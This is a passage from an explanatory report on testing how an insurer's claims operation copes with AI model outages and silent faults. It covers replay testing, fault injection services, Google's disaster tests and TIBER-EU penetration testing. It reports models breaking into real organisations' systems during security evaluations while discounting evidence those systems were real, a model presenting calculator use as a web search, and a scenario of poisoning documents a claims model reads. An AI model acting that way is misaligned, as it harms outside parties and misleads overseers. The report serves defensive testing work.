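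A partial remedy is to replay the beginning of a recorded run and let the agent finish. *VERSE* (2026) describes a system that repeats an agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the workspace, so that the results come from the environment, and then lets the agent continue. In one experiment, its developers injected faults into 297 successful runs. They first replayed each run unaltered and kept it only if it still succeeded. Without that check, a tester could blame the injected fault for a failure that the replay had caused.

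### Replaying conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the largest documented replay so far, which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To test models before release, OpenAI removed an old model's reply from each conversation, had a candidate model write a new one, and counted how often the new replies contained misbehavior. After release, it compared these forecast rates with those in real traffic.

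The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. However, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge in the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, that for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

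Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay environment and production, and tools were particularly difficult. For coding agents, OpenAI thought that repeating old actions on live systems could be dangerous, so it had a second model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model could easily distinguish these runs from real ones. Once the second model had access to the original code and a database of past tool responses, the runs became almost indistinguishable.

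Williams and colleagues call their method a "single-turn approximation" because it regenerates one reply and doesn't show how users would adapt to the new model. This limitation matters little for the insurer's triage model. It is more serious that they had to leave out conversations with attached files, since many claims include photographs of the damage.

### Giving recorded cases to staff

The insurer can recover some of what is lost with shadow traffic by showing its handlers the mistakes logged in a silent trial. It would mix these mistakes with ordinary claims in the staging replica, much as it could replay screened mistakes from a stand-in model.

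The details decide whether the result means anything:

- The records must stand as they did when the claim arrived. If the policy search shows that the insurer has since sent a loss adjuster, the handler can read off the answer.
- Handlers shouldn't get their own claims back. If the team deals out 600 old claims at random among the twelve who first sorted them, about 50 will return to the same person.
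- Claims should arrive at their recorded times, so that the queue grows and shrinks as it did on the day.

Handlers in a replica also know that no customer is waiting. The control team can check how much this affects their behaviour by running the first hour without faults. In normal work, handlers change about 6% of routes, or nine of 150 claims an hour. If they change 18 in that first hour, they are probably more suspicious than usual and will catch more wrong routes in the exercise than they would on an ordinary day.

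### Simulated people

Language models can play the part of users at any hour and for little money, but they may not rely on an AI as human handlers would. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared simulated users with the people in an earlier study, who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded unsure, people relied on it 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the subject. One simulated user did so 66% to 93% of the time, and another never relied on the AI.

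The best of the simulated users missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were worse than assuming no difference. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks and found that more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. The simulated customers were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly where people would have objected, which inflated the agent's success rate.

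*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and that simulated customers exposed different failures from real ones. Simulated policyholders could still be useful for generating traffic in a replica, but the insurer shouldn't use simulated handlers to estimate how often real handlers accept a wrong route.

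### What a twin can calculate

A digital twin of the claims floor would read the live queue every few minutes, along with the number of handlers at work and their recent speed. The insurer could then use the twin to estimate what would happen if the AI model failed now. Electricity grid operators have long done something similar, using a regularly updated model of the network to calculate the effect of losing any one line or power station.

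Suppose 150 claims arrive each hour and the model is down from 14:00 to 17:00. If sorting a claim by hand takes six minutes, twelve handlers sort 120 an hour and have 90 claims waiting at 17:00. If it takes eight minutes, they sort 90 an hour and have 180 waiting. If a storm doubled the number of claims, the backlog would be 540 or 630.

The twin makes such calculations easy, but somebody has to supply the sorting time and, for silent faults, the rate at which handlers catch errors. Of 50 wrong routes, ten get through if handlers catch 80% and 30 get through if they catch 40%. A team can measure both the sorting time and the catch rate in an afternoon on the staging replica. The twin can then use them to simulate storms, holidays and week-long outages that nobody could rehearse.

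Companies also use the word "twin" more loosely. Willison describes StrongDM, a software company that has coding agents write its programs. It tests the agents' code in a "Digital Twin Universe" of working imitations of commercial services, such as the workplace chat program Slack. By the definitions used here, these are staging replicas, since they are not updated with live data. Willison says such copies were always possible but too expensive until coding agents could build them.

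### Simulators for AI-written software

Deterministic simulation runs a program in an artificial environment that controls its clock, network and random numbers. The tester can delay messages or crash machines, and can repeat any failure exactly. The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reports that corporate officers say demand for such tools is rising as companies build more applications with AI.

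A bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, shows why it helps to trigger bugs deliberately. The bug had existed since 2010 and depended on precise timing. *Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026) quotes SQLite's developers as saying that they never managed to reproduce it "organically" and had to add special test code to trigger it. Sverre works for Antithesis, which sells a deterministic simulator.

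The evidence for how well these products work comes largely from their sellers. Antithesis' *Verifying that AI-developed software actually works* (2026), an advertisement for a product demonstration, credits the simulator with finding more than 75 severe bugs for the database company MongoDB that all other testing had missed. It omits how long the search took and what the other testing involved. The reported bugs were also in ordinary software. A rented language model runs outside the simulator, so the insurer would have to substitute recorded answers. The insurer could then test how its application handles a late or missing route, but not whether a route is right.

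### A test environment with an open connection

These settings protect outsiders only if they are actually separated from production. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security evaluations. The evaluations ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside partner. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

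In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic also faulted the models for recklessness and for discounting evidence that the systems were real, but it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

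Instructions that call an environment closed don't close it. The insurer's replica could fail in a more ordinary way, for instance if engineers copied the production settings along with the software and left in the address of the real payment system. Before each exercise, someone who didn't build the replica should try to send a payment, a letter and a web request from inside it, and confirm that all three fail. The replica should hold only dummy passwords, and the network should block and log every outgoing connection so that the control team doesn't have to rely on the settings of the software under test.

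## Tests run by providers and fault injection sold as a service

The insurer can cut its own connection to the model and see how its claims staff cope, but only the provider can make the service itself fail. This matters because many companies share the same model, and one customer's simulation leaves it working for all the others.

Suppose the insurer also buys fraud-scoring software from another company, and that software calls the same model over its own connection. If the control team blocks the model at the insurer's gateway, the fraud scores will keep arriving, whereas a real outage would stop them. A real outage would probably also make the insurer's fallback provider busier than usual, because other customers would be switching to it at the same time.

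| Question | Can the insurer's simulation answer it? | Can a real failure at the provider answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can handlers sort claims by hand? | Yes | Yes, if it lasts long enough |
| Does the switch to a second provider work? | Yes, but only under ordinary load | Yes, with other customers switching too |
| What else at the insurer depends on the model? | Only for the connections the team thought to cut | Yes, including connections through other suppliers |
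| Does the provider notice that its answers have got worse? | No | Yes, if the fault is a silent one |
| Can the provider's staff repair the fault and warn customers? | No; a controller plays the support desk | Yes |

On the other hand, the insurer can run its simulation without affecting any other company.

### What Google's disaster tests found

Google has deliberately caused failures in its own systems since 2006 through its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT). According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, the programme began with role-playing exercises. By 2012, when Krishnan, who worked on it, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected*, it had become an annual company-wide event lasting several days. The organisers broke live systems and kept key experts and managers from taking part, to see whether everyone else could cope without them.

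The first major outage took down the main servers that managed Google's source code. It revealed several critical functions that depended on those servers and had no copy elsewhere. A later exercise simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers took down a real data centre that ran internal systems, and some teams responded by moving their services to their own workstations. That failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters. The outage then disrupted the login systems and locked most teams out of their workstations, so the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafés.

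Many of the problems were in procedures, not software:

- **Alerts:** Offices elsewhere had to take over round-the-clock duty, but redirecting the alerts to them depended on a system that the outage had affected.
- **Approvals:** The system for approving internal business kept working, but the critical approvers were all in Mountain View and out of reach. They were also the people who could have changed the list of approvers.
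- **Emergency calls:** In the first exercise, exactly one person found the communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the line could hold only 40.
- **Fuel:** A data centre running on generators needed diesel costing a six-digit sum. Staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to pay with a personal credit card.

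No customer could have discovered these problems from outside. A model provider might similarly find that its engineers use the failed model to read the logs they need to repair it. The insurer can use part of this method by running a session without the one engineer who understands the gateway.

DiRT occupied hundreds of engineers and operations staff for several days, caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. To limit the damage, specialists from several teams reviewed each test, and every test needed a plan for reversing it. Staff in a command centre monitored all the tests and could stop any of them. The organisers exempted services that they already knew would fail and counted them as having failed, but services expected to pass still had to be tested.

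Krishnan gives examples of what the exercises found, but doesn't estimate how many real outages they prevented. The exercises also left Google with some wrong expectations. Network Computing quotes Krishnan as saying that Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US east coast in 2012, "corrected a lot of our assumptions". For an AI provider, the larger gap is that the outages in Krishnan's account were obvious, and no exercise made a Google service return believable wrong answers to see who would notice.

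### Outages that discourage over-reliance

Google has also taken services down because they were too reliable. Chubby is an internal service that lets programs on many computers agree on which of them may do a particular task. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams built software as if it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways the public could see.

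Marc Alvidrez, a Google engineer, describes the remedy in the company's book on running reliable systems. Each quarter, engineers take Chubby down on purpose if real failures have not already pushed its availability below target. Teams that depend on it too heavily then find out soon after they begin to do so. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the same book, explains more generally that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised.

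The target determines how long such an outage can last. If a service aims for 99.9% availability, it can be down for about 131 minutes in a 91-day quarter. If real failures have used up 40 of those minutes, engineers can cause an outage of about an hour and a half.

Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, describe a second case at Google, involving servers meant only for testing. Experimental services that used them gradually became critical, and a few hours of downtime caused widespread alarm. Every quarter, the servers' owners now send a warning and then block everyone except a short list of approved users for several hours, or until the block causes a major problem. Afterwards they receive a list of the services that should not have been using the servers, and help to move those services.

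The insurer could do the same with its own gateway. It would announce that the model will be off on Thursday afternoon, then check which programs besides claims triage send requests that fail. The test would reveal forgotten dependencies and give handlers practice at sorting claims by hand, but it wouldn't measure how quickly staff notice a fault, because everyone has been warned.

A commercial provider has less freedom to cause outages for tests than a team serving its own colleagues. Ross and Rensin give the example of a service with an internal target of 99.95% monthly availability and a contractual promise of 99.9%. In a 30-day month, the internal target allows about 22 minutes of downtime, and the provider owes customers compensation after about 43 minutes. A 22-minute outage would affect about 54 of the insurer's claims. It would be long enough to test an automatic switch to another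 model, but too short to test an afternoon of manual work.

### How a managed fault-injection service works

Cloud companies also sell tools with which customers can break their own systems. In AWS Fault Injection Service (FIS), from Amazon's cloud business, an experiment has four main parts:

1. The template lists the actions, such as stopping a server or delaying traffic, with their order and settings. Many timed actions can last from one minute to 12 hours.
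2. The targets are the resources that the actions affect. The insurer could label its test servers and have FIS select only those.
3. The permissions limit what FIS can do. Each action needs specific rights, so the insurer can set up an account role for experiments that has no rights over production.
4. The stop conditions are alarms in Amazon's monitoring service. If one goes off, FIS ends the experiment, which makes it an automatic abort criterion.

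Ending an experiment removes an injected delay, but it doesn't bring back a server that FIS has permanently deleted. FIS also has to allow for losing contact with the systems it has disturbed. When it moves traffic out of one group of data centres, the instruction expires after a minute unless FIS renews it, according to AWS's list of actions. The insurer's injection proxy could likewise return to normal answers whenever it loses contact with the control team.

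Some actions in Amazon's Fault Injection Service (FIS) make Amazon's own services return errors to a single customer. The customer can choose what percentage of a program's requests to EC2, Amazon's server rental service, will fail. AWS News' *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams announces new Fault Injection Service (FIS) actions* (2025) reports a similar option for Kinesis, which carries streams of data. The customer doesn't have to build an imitation of the service, and other customers aren't affected. A model provider could do the same with a test key that returns errors, slow answers or answers from an older model. The insurer should ask its provider for such a key.

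Microsoft's *Proving application resilience on Azure with Chaos Studio* describes Workspaces, a new version of Azure Chaos Studio that starts from whole outages instead of single faults. It was in public preview, with general release planned for late 2026. The customer selects part of an Azure account, and the software identifies the resources there and recommends scenarios. One scenario empties a cache, restarts a database and crashes an application together, so that a rush of requests reaches the database. The software then produces a report that separates the effects of the drill from normal variation.

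Microsoft also lets AI agents run these scenarios without a person involved. A customer who allows this should permit the agent to break only a test system.

### Slow and missing answers, but not wrong ones

These tools can simulate the loss of a hosted model more easily than a decline in the quality of its answers. A version of AWS's list of FIS actions from before AWS added Kinesis in October 2025 has none for Amazon Bedrock or any other hosted model. AWS has added actions since then, so the insurer should check the current list.

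Even the older list would let the insurer interfere with its connection to a model. FIS can delay traffic to a named web domain, drop some of the data, or block a list of addresses. If the insurer's application runs on Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, FIS can delay each run by up to 15 minutes or return a chosen error code. FIS has no ready-made action that changes "loss adjuster" to "pay at once", but it can run a customer's own script on a server, so the insurer could use it to start and stop its injection proxy. FIS would then supply the timing, permissions and alarms.

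In November 2025, AWS (2025) added two scenarios for partial failures, which it says are more common than complete outages. One slows an application within a single group of data centres without changing the content of its answers.

Microsoft has said that its catalogue will move towards faults specific to AI, such as document searches that drift, limits on how much text a model will process, and models that behave differently under load. The scenarios already available cover the systems an AI application depends on, such as databases, networks and logins.

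Faults of this kind are still useful for testing automatic defences. Gremlin, a company that sells fault-injection software, recommends a circuit breaker for applications that depend on an AI provider. The breaker blocks calls after enough of them fail, then lets some through after a set time to see whether the provider has recovered. The insurer could simulate an outage to check whether its breaker trips. Fifty wrong routes in an afternoon would not trip it, because the calls that returned them would still count as successful.

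### Monthly experiments and quarterly game days

In its guidance for AI agents, AWS recommends fault-injection experiments at least monthly and game days every quarter. Teams should run the experiments in non-production environments and the game days in environments that resemble production. The criteria for each scenario should specify the fallback, the acceptable loss of capability, and the target recovery time. For an outage at its provider, the insurer might require the gateway to switch models within 30 seconds, the second model to route at least 90 of 100 reference claims correctly, and normal service to resume within five minutes of the fault's end.

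The guidance also recommends running the tests automatically before each software release and blocking the release if they fail. This catches mistakes in the insurer's own changes, but the provider's changes don't go through the insurer's release process, so the insurer also needs tests on a fixed schedule. If a provider's change breaks the fallback on a random day, a monthly test will find the problem after about 15 days on average, and a quarterly one after about 45.

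AWS says such problems will accumulate unless tests run at least monthly, but it gives no data to support that interval. It also sells the tool its guidance recommends.

### What regulators require of suppliers

Financial regulators in the UK and the EU now supervise some technology suppliers directly, because a single failure can disrupt many firms. As background to the UK's decision, Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 cloud outage that affected many financial firms. Firms also depend heavily on AI from outside suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

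In the UK, the Treasury designates suppliers as critical third parties, and three regulators then oversee them together. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists the nine suppliers designated by 17 November 2026. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July, and BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

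These suppliers have to carry out resilience tests and regular self-assessments, according to Tech Monitor. The rules provide for scenario tests of whether a supplier could keep an important service going through a severe disruption, and for exercises of its incident playbook, the written plan for handling a serious failure. The oversight covers only specific services on which the financial system depends, so Amazon's place on the list doesn't mean that regulators examine how the models on Bedrock might fail.

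The EU's digital resilience law for finance (DORA) has a similar system. In November 2025, three EU regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). A lead overseer can demand information from a supplier, inspect it and issue recommendations. DORA's penetration tests of live systems are separate from this oversight.

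Neither list includes Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the EU's criteria in future. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), AI companies have expressed interest in joining the system, but there is no timetable for designating them.

Under both systems, financial firms remain responsible for risks from their suppliers. Business Quarter notes that these suppliers include model developers whose technology reaches a firm through another company's software, as with the insurer's fraud scores.

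### Who should choose the fault

A provider knows best how its service could fail, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. If it designs its own test, it can choose a failure it already handles well.

Google's early experience shows that teams can write weak tests for themselves without any bad intent. At first, product teams wrote their own DiRT tests, which had to be safe and cause no disruption. Krishnan admits that some were not very useful, although the easy start persuaded teams to take part. Later, a central technical team designed all the major tests and judged the quality of the rest.

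The central team also worked for Google, but Google had good reason to want honest results, because it loses advertising revenue when its search engine is down. A model provider has a similar reason to prevent outages but less incentive to look for silent faults, because a provider that charges by the amount of text earns as much from a wrong route as from a right one, and the customer may never notice the error.

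Microsoft bases its catalogue of ready-made scenarios on real Azure incidents, which an outsider could not do as well, but it also chooses which incidents to include. The scenarios mostly check whether customers have set up their own systems to survive a failure, so passing them does not show how often Azure fails or how well Microsoft would respond.

One remedy is to let the customer or a regulator choose the fault while the provider carries it out. The two sides would agree on the size of the fault and the pass mark beforehand, and the customer would receive the full record of the test. A single insurer may have too little influence to obtain these terms, but a group of insurers or their regulator might have enough.

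For example, the provider could give the insurer a test key and agree to use a worse model for requests made with that key on one of the next 20 working days. The provider would record the date in a sealed note. The insurer would use the key to send 100 reference claims eight times a day, and at the end of the month it would say which day it thought the worse model was used. If the normal model misroutes 5% of claims, a typical day would have about 40 errors.

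Suppose errors are independent and the insurer guesses that the worse model ran on the day with the most errors. If that model gets 10% wrong, its day will have about 80 errors, and the insurer will almost always guess correctly. If it gets 6% wrong, its day will have only about 48, and the insurer will be right about one time in three. The provider could run its own monitors on the same traffic, without warning the staff who watch them, to find out whether its monitoring identifies the day more reliably than the insurer does.

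## Threat-led penetration testing of live financial systems

In threat-led penetration testing, authorised outside testers use current intelligence about real attackers to try to break into a large financial firm's live systems, and the staff who defend those systems don't know about the test. Rules cover who chooses the attack, who knows about it and who can stop it. These rules are a useful precedent for injecting AI faults into a live service, but they don't allow testers to make the service worse.

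A threat-led test covers the whole organisation, including the employee who might open a malicious email and the monitoring staff who might overlook the attack that follows, while an ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. Security specialists call the attackers the red team and the defenders the blue team.

### From CBEST to binding EU rules

The UK has run these tests since 2014 under a programme called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators ask a firm to take part, and the firm hires accredited companies to gather the intelligence and carry out the attack. The process takes nine to twelve months on average, including about 14 weeks for the penetration-testing phase.

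The European Central Bank (ECB) introduced a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. Each country could decide whether to adopt it. An updated version, dated January 2025, appeared that February, according to the *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025), in which the Maltese regulator, the MFSA, sets out its own version of the scheme.

The EU's DORA law then made the tests compulsory for selected firms. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which closely mirrors TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the largest banks, explains that the law sets out what a test must achieve and TIBER-EU describes how to run one. Only the law is binding, and it normally requires a test at least every three years.

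The duty to carry out threat-led penetration testing falls on firms whose failure could harm the wider financial system. An insurer is considered only if it collects more than €1.5 billion a year in premiums, holds more than €10 billion to cover future claims, and meets other criteria. An insurer with twelve household claims handlers would probably be too small, but it could still use the method.

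### A test from notification to attestation

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) puts the steps in this order:

| Step | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Start | The authority writes to the firm and appoints a test manager |
| Initiation | Within 3 months | The firm names a control team lead, drafts a plan and picks a code name |
| Scoping and hiring | Within 6 months of the start | The firm chooses what to test and hires its intelligence company and testers |
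| Threat intelligence | About 4–6 weeks | The intelligence company studies the firm and its likely attackers |
| Attack plan | About 2–3 weeks | The testers turn at least three scenarios into detailed plans |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks | The testers attack |
| Reports, replay and joint review | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end | Testers and defenders compare what each side did |
| Summary and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's check of the reports | The firm lists the weaknesses and who will fix them |
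| Attestation | End | The authority certifies that the firm followed the rules |

A firm that used all the time allowed, with a 12-week attack, would need 62 to 65 weeks, plus the authority's own checking time.

To scope the test, the firm first identifies its critical functions, those whose disruption would seriously damage its finances, services or legal compliance. For each system that supports these functions, it sets at least one flag, a specific objective for the testers to reach. A large insurer might choose claims payment as a critical function, and one flag might be to change the bank account on an approved claim.

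The intelligence company looks for whatever a real attacker could find, such as leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing social media posts by employees. It also studies which criminals or states might target the firm and how they work. The scenarios together must cover a loss of service, altered data and leaked information. One scenario can be a "scenario-X", which need not be based on intelligence about known attackers.

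During active testing, the red team tries to get in, move through the network, reach the flags and get out again. Suppose the testers spend three weeks sending deceptive emails to claims staff, and nobody falls for them. A criminal gang could keep trying for a year, but the testers have only a few weeks left, so the control team can give them a leg-up, such as an ordinary employee's account and laptop. It should not hand over the flag or switch off security controls. The test manager has to approve any leg-up that isn't in the attack plan, and the final report lists them all.

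After that leg-up, the test can still show whether the defenders notice an intruder inside the network, but not whether the intruder would have got in without help.

If a defender catches the testers, the control team looks for a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the two sides can finish the test together. One method is "catch-and-release", in which the testers carry on until the defenders detect them, then resume.

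When the attack ends, the control team lead tells the defenders, known as the blue team, about it. The testers have four weeks to write a report, and the defenders then match their own alerts and actions to it. Both sides then replay the attack step by step. In another session, called purple teaming, they explore what else the testers could have done and how the defenders might have responded. This session can be a tabletop discussion or take place on live systems.

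The insurer's claims handlers should give their account first, as in a simulator debriefing, because most of what they noticed exists only in their memories.

The attestation records how the firm ran the test, including the dates, the functions in scope and any of those the testers left out, but it does not grade the defence. Authorities in other EU countries can accept it instead of ordering their own test.

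### The control team at the top of the chain

The tested firm runs the test through its control team. Outside this team, only the firm's management body, the testers, the intelligence company and the authority should know about the test. According to the European Commission's regulation, this is because security staff who expected a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

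Some control team members must be at the top of the security escalation chain, the sequence of people told about an incident as it becomes more serious. Suppose an analyst spots a strange login and tells a supervisor, who tells the head of security. In a real attack, the head of security might call the police, warn other banks or disconnect the payment system. If the head of security belongs to the control team, the analyst and the supervisor can respond as they normally would, and the head of security can stop the report before anyone outside the firm acts on it.

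The insurer's exercise needs the same arrangement on two reporting chains. A handler would report odd routes to a team leader and then the head of claims, while an engineer would report a suspicious log entry to the head of IT. If only the head of IT knew about the exercise, the head of claims might write to policyholders about a fault that the control team had invented.

The control team can pause or end a test at any time if it fears damage to a system, and it might also pause one if it discovers a real intruder. The ECB framework leaves the decision to judgement and sets no numerical threshold. An exercise that injects wrong AI answers would need a threshold, because the harm is harder to see than a crashed server.

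The test manager, who works for the authority, monitors the test but does not run it. Under TIBER-EU, the manager can refuse to recognise a test if the firm breaks the rules or someone breaches the test's secrecy. The firm may still finish the test for its own benefit.

### What completed tests have found

UK regulators publish anonymised CBEST findings each year. Before 2023, only the participating firms received them, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) says the aim is to share the lessons with the whole UK financial sector.

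The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and providers of market infrastructure. It counts 469 successful attack tactics, or about 36 per test. Many exploited basic weaknesses:

- Some firms had unpatched or inconsistently configured computers.
- Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders.
- Help desks dealt with callers without properly checking who they were.
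- Poorly tuned monitoring missed early signs of an attack, or failed to spot data leaving the network.
- Weak barriers between parts of a network, including between development and production, gave intruders more room to move.

The monitoring failures are the most relevant to AI faults. Even at important financial institutions, some alarms didn't work well enough when live systems were attacked. A firm that only discussed its monitoring in a meeting might not have learned this.

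The findings don't include how often or how quickly the defenders detected the testers, or how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. Another firm can use them to decide what to check, but not as a benchmark for detection latency or coverage.

### What the insurer can borrow

Besides the control team, several parts of the framework would suit an exercise with AI faults:

| Element | In a bank's test | In the insurer's exercise |
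|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Contracts permit acts that could otherwise be crimes, and the management body approves the scope | The board approves the fault specification, and lawyers check the model provider's terms |
| Managed secrecy | Everyone uses a code name for the test, and the control team is as small as possible | The team keeps a list of who knows the date and which claims it will alter |
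| Risk assessment | The control team reviews the risks before and during the test | The same, with separate entries for wrong payments and delayed claims |
| Clean-up | Testers remove their tools, which also have limits on where and until when they can run | The proxy alters only the listed claims and stops at 17:00 even if nobody switches it off |
| Shared learning | Both sides replay the attack, and authorities can pass on anonymised lessons | Handlers and engineers compare timelines, and the insurer shares the results with its trade association |

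The risk assessment must cover harm caused by the defenders as well as by the testers. An engineer who suspects the gateway might restart it, interrupting other services that use the same model. A team leader might stop using the model in production as well as in the exercise. The control team needs to plan for these reactions because they could do more damage than the injected fault.

Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU has a pass mark. This makes it easier for a firm to choose a difficult test and report its weaknesses honestly, but it doesn't remove the temptation to look good. The Bank of England tells testers to report any firm that leaves vulnerable systems out of scope, warns its security staff about the test or presses for a favourable report.

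CBEST's regulatory teams include the firm's supervisors, while TIBER-EU strongly encourages authorities to use test managers who don't supervise the firm being tested. The insurer could follow TIBER-EU's approach by choosing a control team lead who doesn't write the handlers' performance reviews.

An exercise can test a chaos experiment's hypothesis without a pass mark. If handlers miss more wrong routes than the insurer predicted, the hypothesis has failed, and the insurer has learned something it can act on.

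### The ban on compromising continuity

Under TIBER-EU, a firm's contracts with its testers should forbid activities such as bribing employees, making uncontrolled changes to information, and "intentional compromise of the continuity" of critical functions. The European Commission regulation makes the last two bans law. Testers can therefore break into a live payment system, but they can't deliberately degrade its service.

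Every test must nevertheless include a scenario that threatens availability. Testers can meet this requirement by showing that they could have stopped the service. The Bank of England guide describes a test that continues until a destructive attack would be possible, then ends before any damage. It notes that this has less impact than testing a system fully, and advises firms to explore such scenarios outside CBEST.

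Stopping at that point still tests many of the defences against a break-in. By the time testers can shut down a payment server, they may have sent deceptive emails, used stolen passwords and moved between several computers, and the defenders have had weeks to notice.

A silent AI fault gives no such warning. If the insurer's control team gained the ability to alter routes in production and stopped there, the handlers would see only the model's usual answers, and the test would not show whether they catch wrong ones. The handlers' part in the defence starts when a wrong route appears on the screen, and by then the service has already become worse.

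Routing 50 of 600 claims wrongly goes against the purpose of the rules, even if claims keep moving. DORA's definition of a critical function refers to "defective" performance as well as discontinued or failed performance, and paying claims that still need an inspection would be defective. The wording does leave the insurer some room to argue that the errors don't interrupt anything, and that a change is "controlled" if the team has listed every altered claim and can reverse it.

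The ban covers testers and intelligence companies in a regulated penetration test. It does not by itself stop a firm from running a separate fault experiment. For that, the firm would need another legal basis and its own safeguards, and it could not cite TIBER-EU as permission to give real customers worse answers.

Supervisors have used other exercises to examine recovery, which a penetration test can't fully cover if it mustn't cause an outage. The ECB (2024) ran a stress test of how 109 banks would respond to and recover from a severe cyber incident, and concluded that they had plans in place but needed to improve. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024), 28 of the banks also had to carry out an actual recovery exercise and undergo an on-site inspection. The insurer could divide its work similarly. Security testers would examine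 who can tamper with the model in production, and handlers would deal with the wrong answers in a replica.

### A fault has no attacker to imitate

Threat intelligence helps testers choose an attack that someone might really attempt. A faulty server update is an accident with no attacker to study, so the insurer would need to base its test on incident records instead, such as Anthropic's postmortems. These records are scarcer than intelligence about attackers because companies rarely publish a full account of incidents in which an AI model's answers got worse.

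A fault also doesn't react to the defence, whereas a human attacker looks for another route into the network if the blue team blocks one. A fault stays the same or changes for reasons unrelated to what the staff do, so fault exercises are easier to repeat and compare. They also don't need leg-ups, because an injection proxy doesn't have to break in.

Some AI failures involve an attacker, and these fit the framework better. An intruder might edit the policy documents that the claims model uses, so that it recommends paying claims the insurer should inspect. Testers could play this intruder, and their flag would be gaining permission to edit one document. They might then add a harmless marked sentence and check whether it reaches the model's prompt. This would test how well the documents are protected and changes are monitored, without altering how any claim is routed.

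A scenario-X doesn't have to imitate a known attacker, so it could suit an attack on an AI model that nobody has yet attempted. It doesn't authorise simulating an accidental fault or using a deliberately worse model, because the European Commission regulation still describes it as based on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat", and the ban on compromising continuity applies to it too.

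The long testing period would be useful even without an attacker. A twelve-week exercise could reproduce a slow start like that of Anthropic's 2025 misrouting fault, which an afternoon exercise has to compress. The insurer could add a few altered cases each day to its handlers' regular training claims, without telling them when the fault would begin.

### One model provider and many firms

A bank can authorise an attack on its own systems, but it can't consent for its suppliers' other customers. This is a particular problem with AI models, because one provider may serve banks, hospitals and software companies from the same computers.

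The EU rules partly address this with the pooled test, which covers several financial firms that share a technology supplier. One firm leads the test and assesses their shared risks, while each of the others has its own control team and assesses its own risks. At least one scenario must cover the supplier's systems. The supplier's staff can be part of the blue team, so the test can also show whether they notice anything. The ECB recommends that firms ensure their service contracts allow testing on the supplier's infrastructure.

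Suppose five insurers rent the same model from one provider. Their claims handlers work on old claims in replicas of the insurers' systems, using test keys that connect to the provider's live service. On a date known only to the control teams, the provider gives worse answers to requests made with those keys. No policyholder receives a wrong decision, and other customers get normal answers. All five insurers face the same fault, so they can compare how quickly each noticed it and which defences helped.

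The provider would need its own control team member high in the escalation chain. Otherwise, an engineer who spotted the fault might move live traffic to other servers or withdraw a healthy version of the model, which would affect customers who had not agreed to take part.

Each additional firm makes a test harder to keep secret. Suppose each control team has five members and each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. With one team, the chance of a leak is about 5%. With six teams, one for each of five insurers and one for the provider, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The ECB advises limiting the number of parties, though mainly because a large test is difficult to organise.

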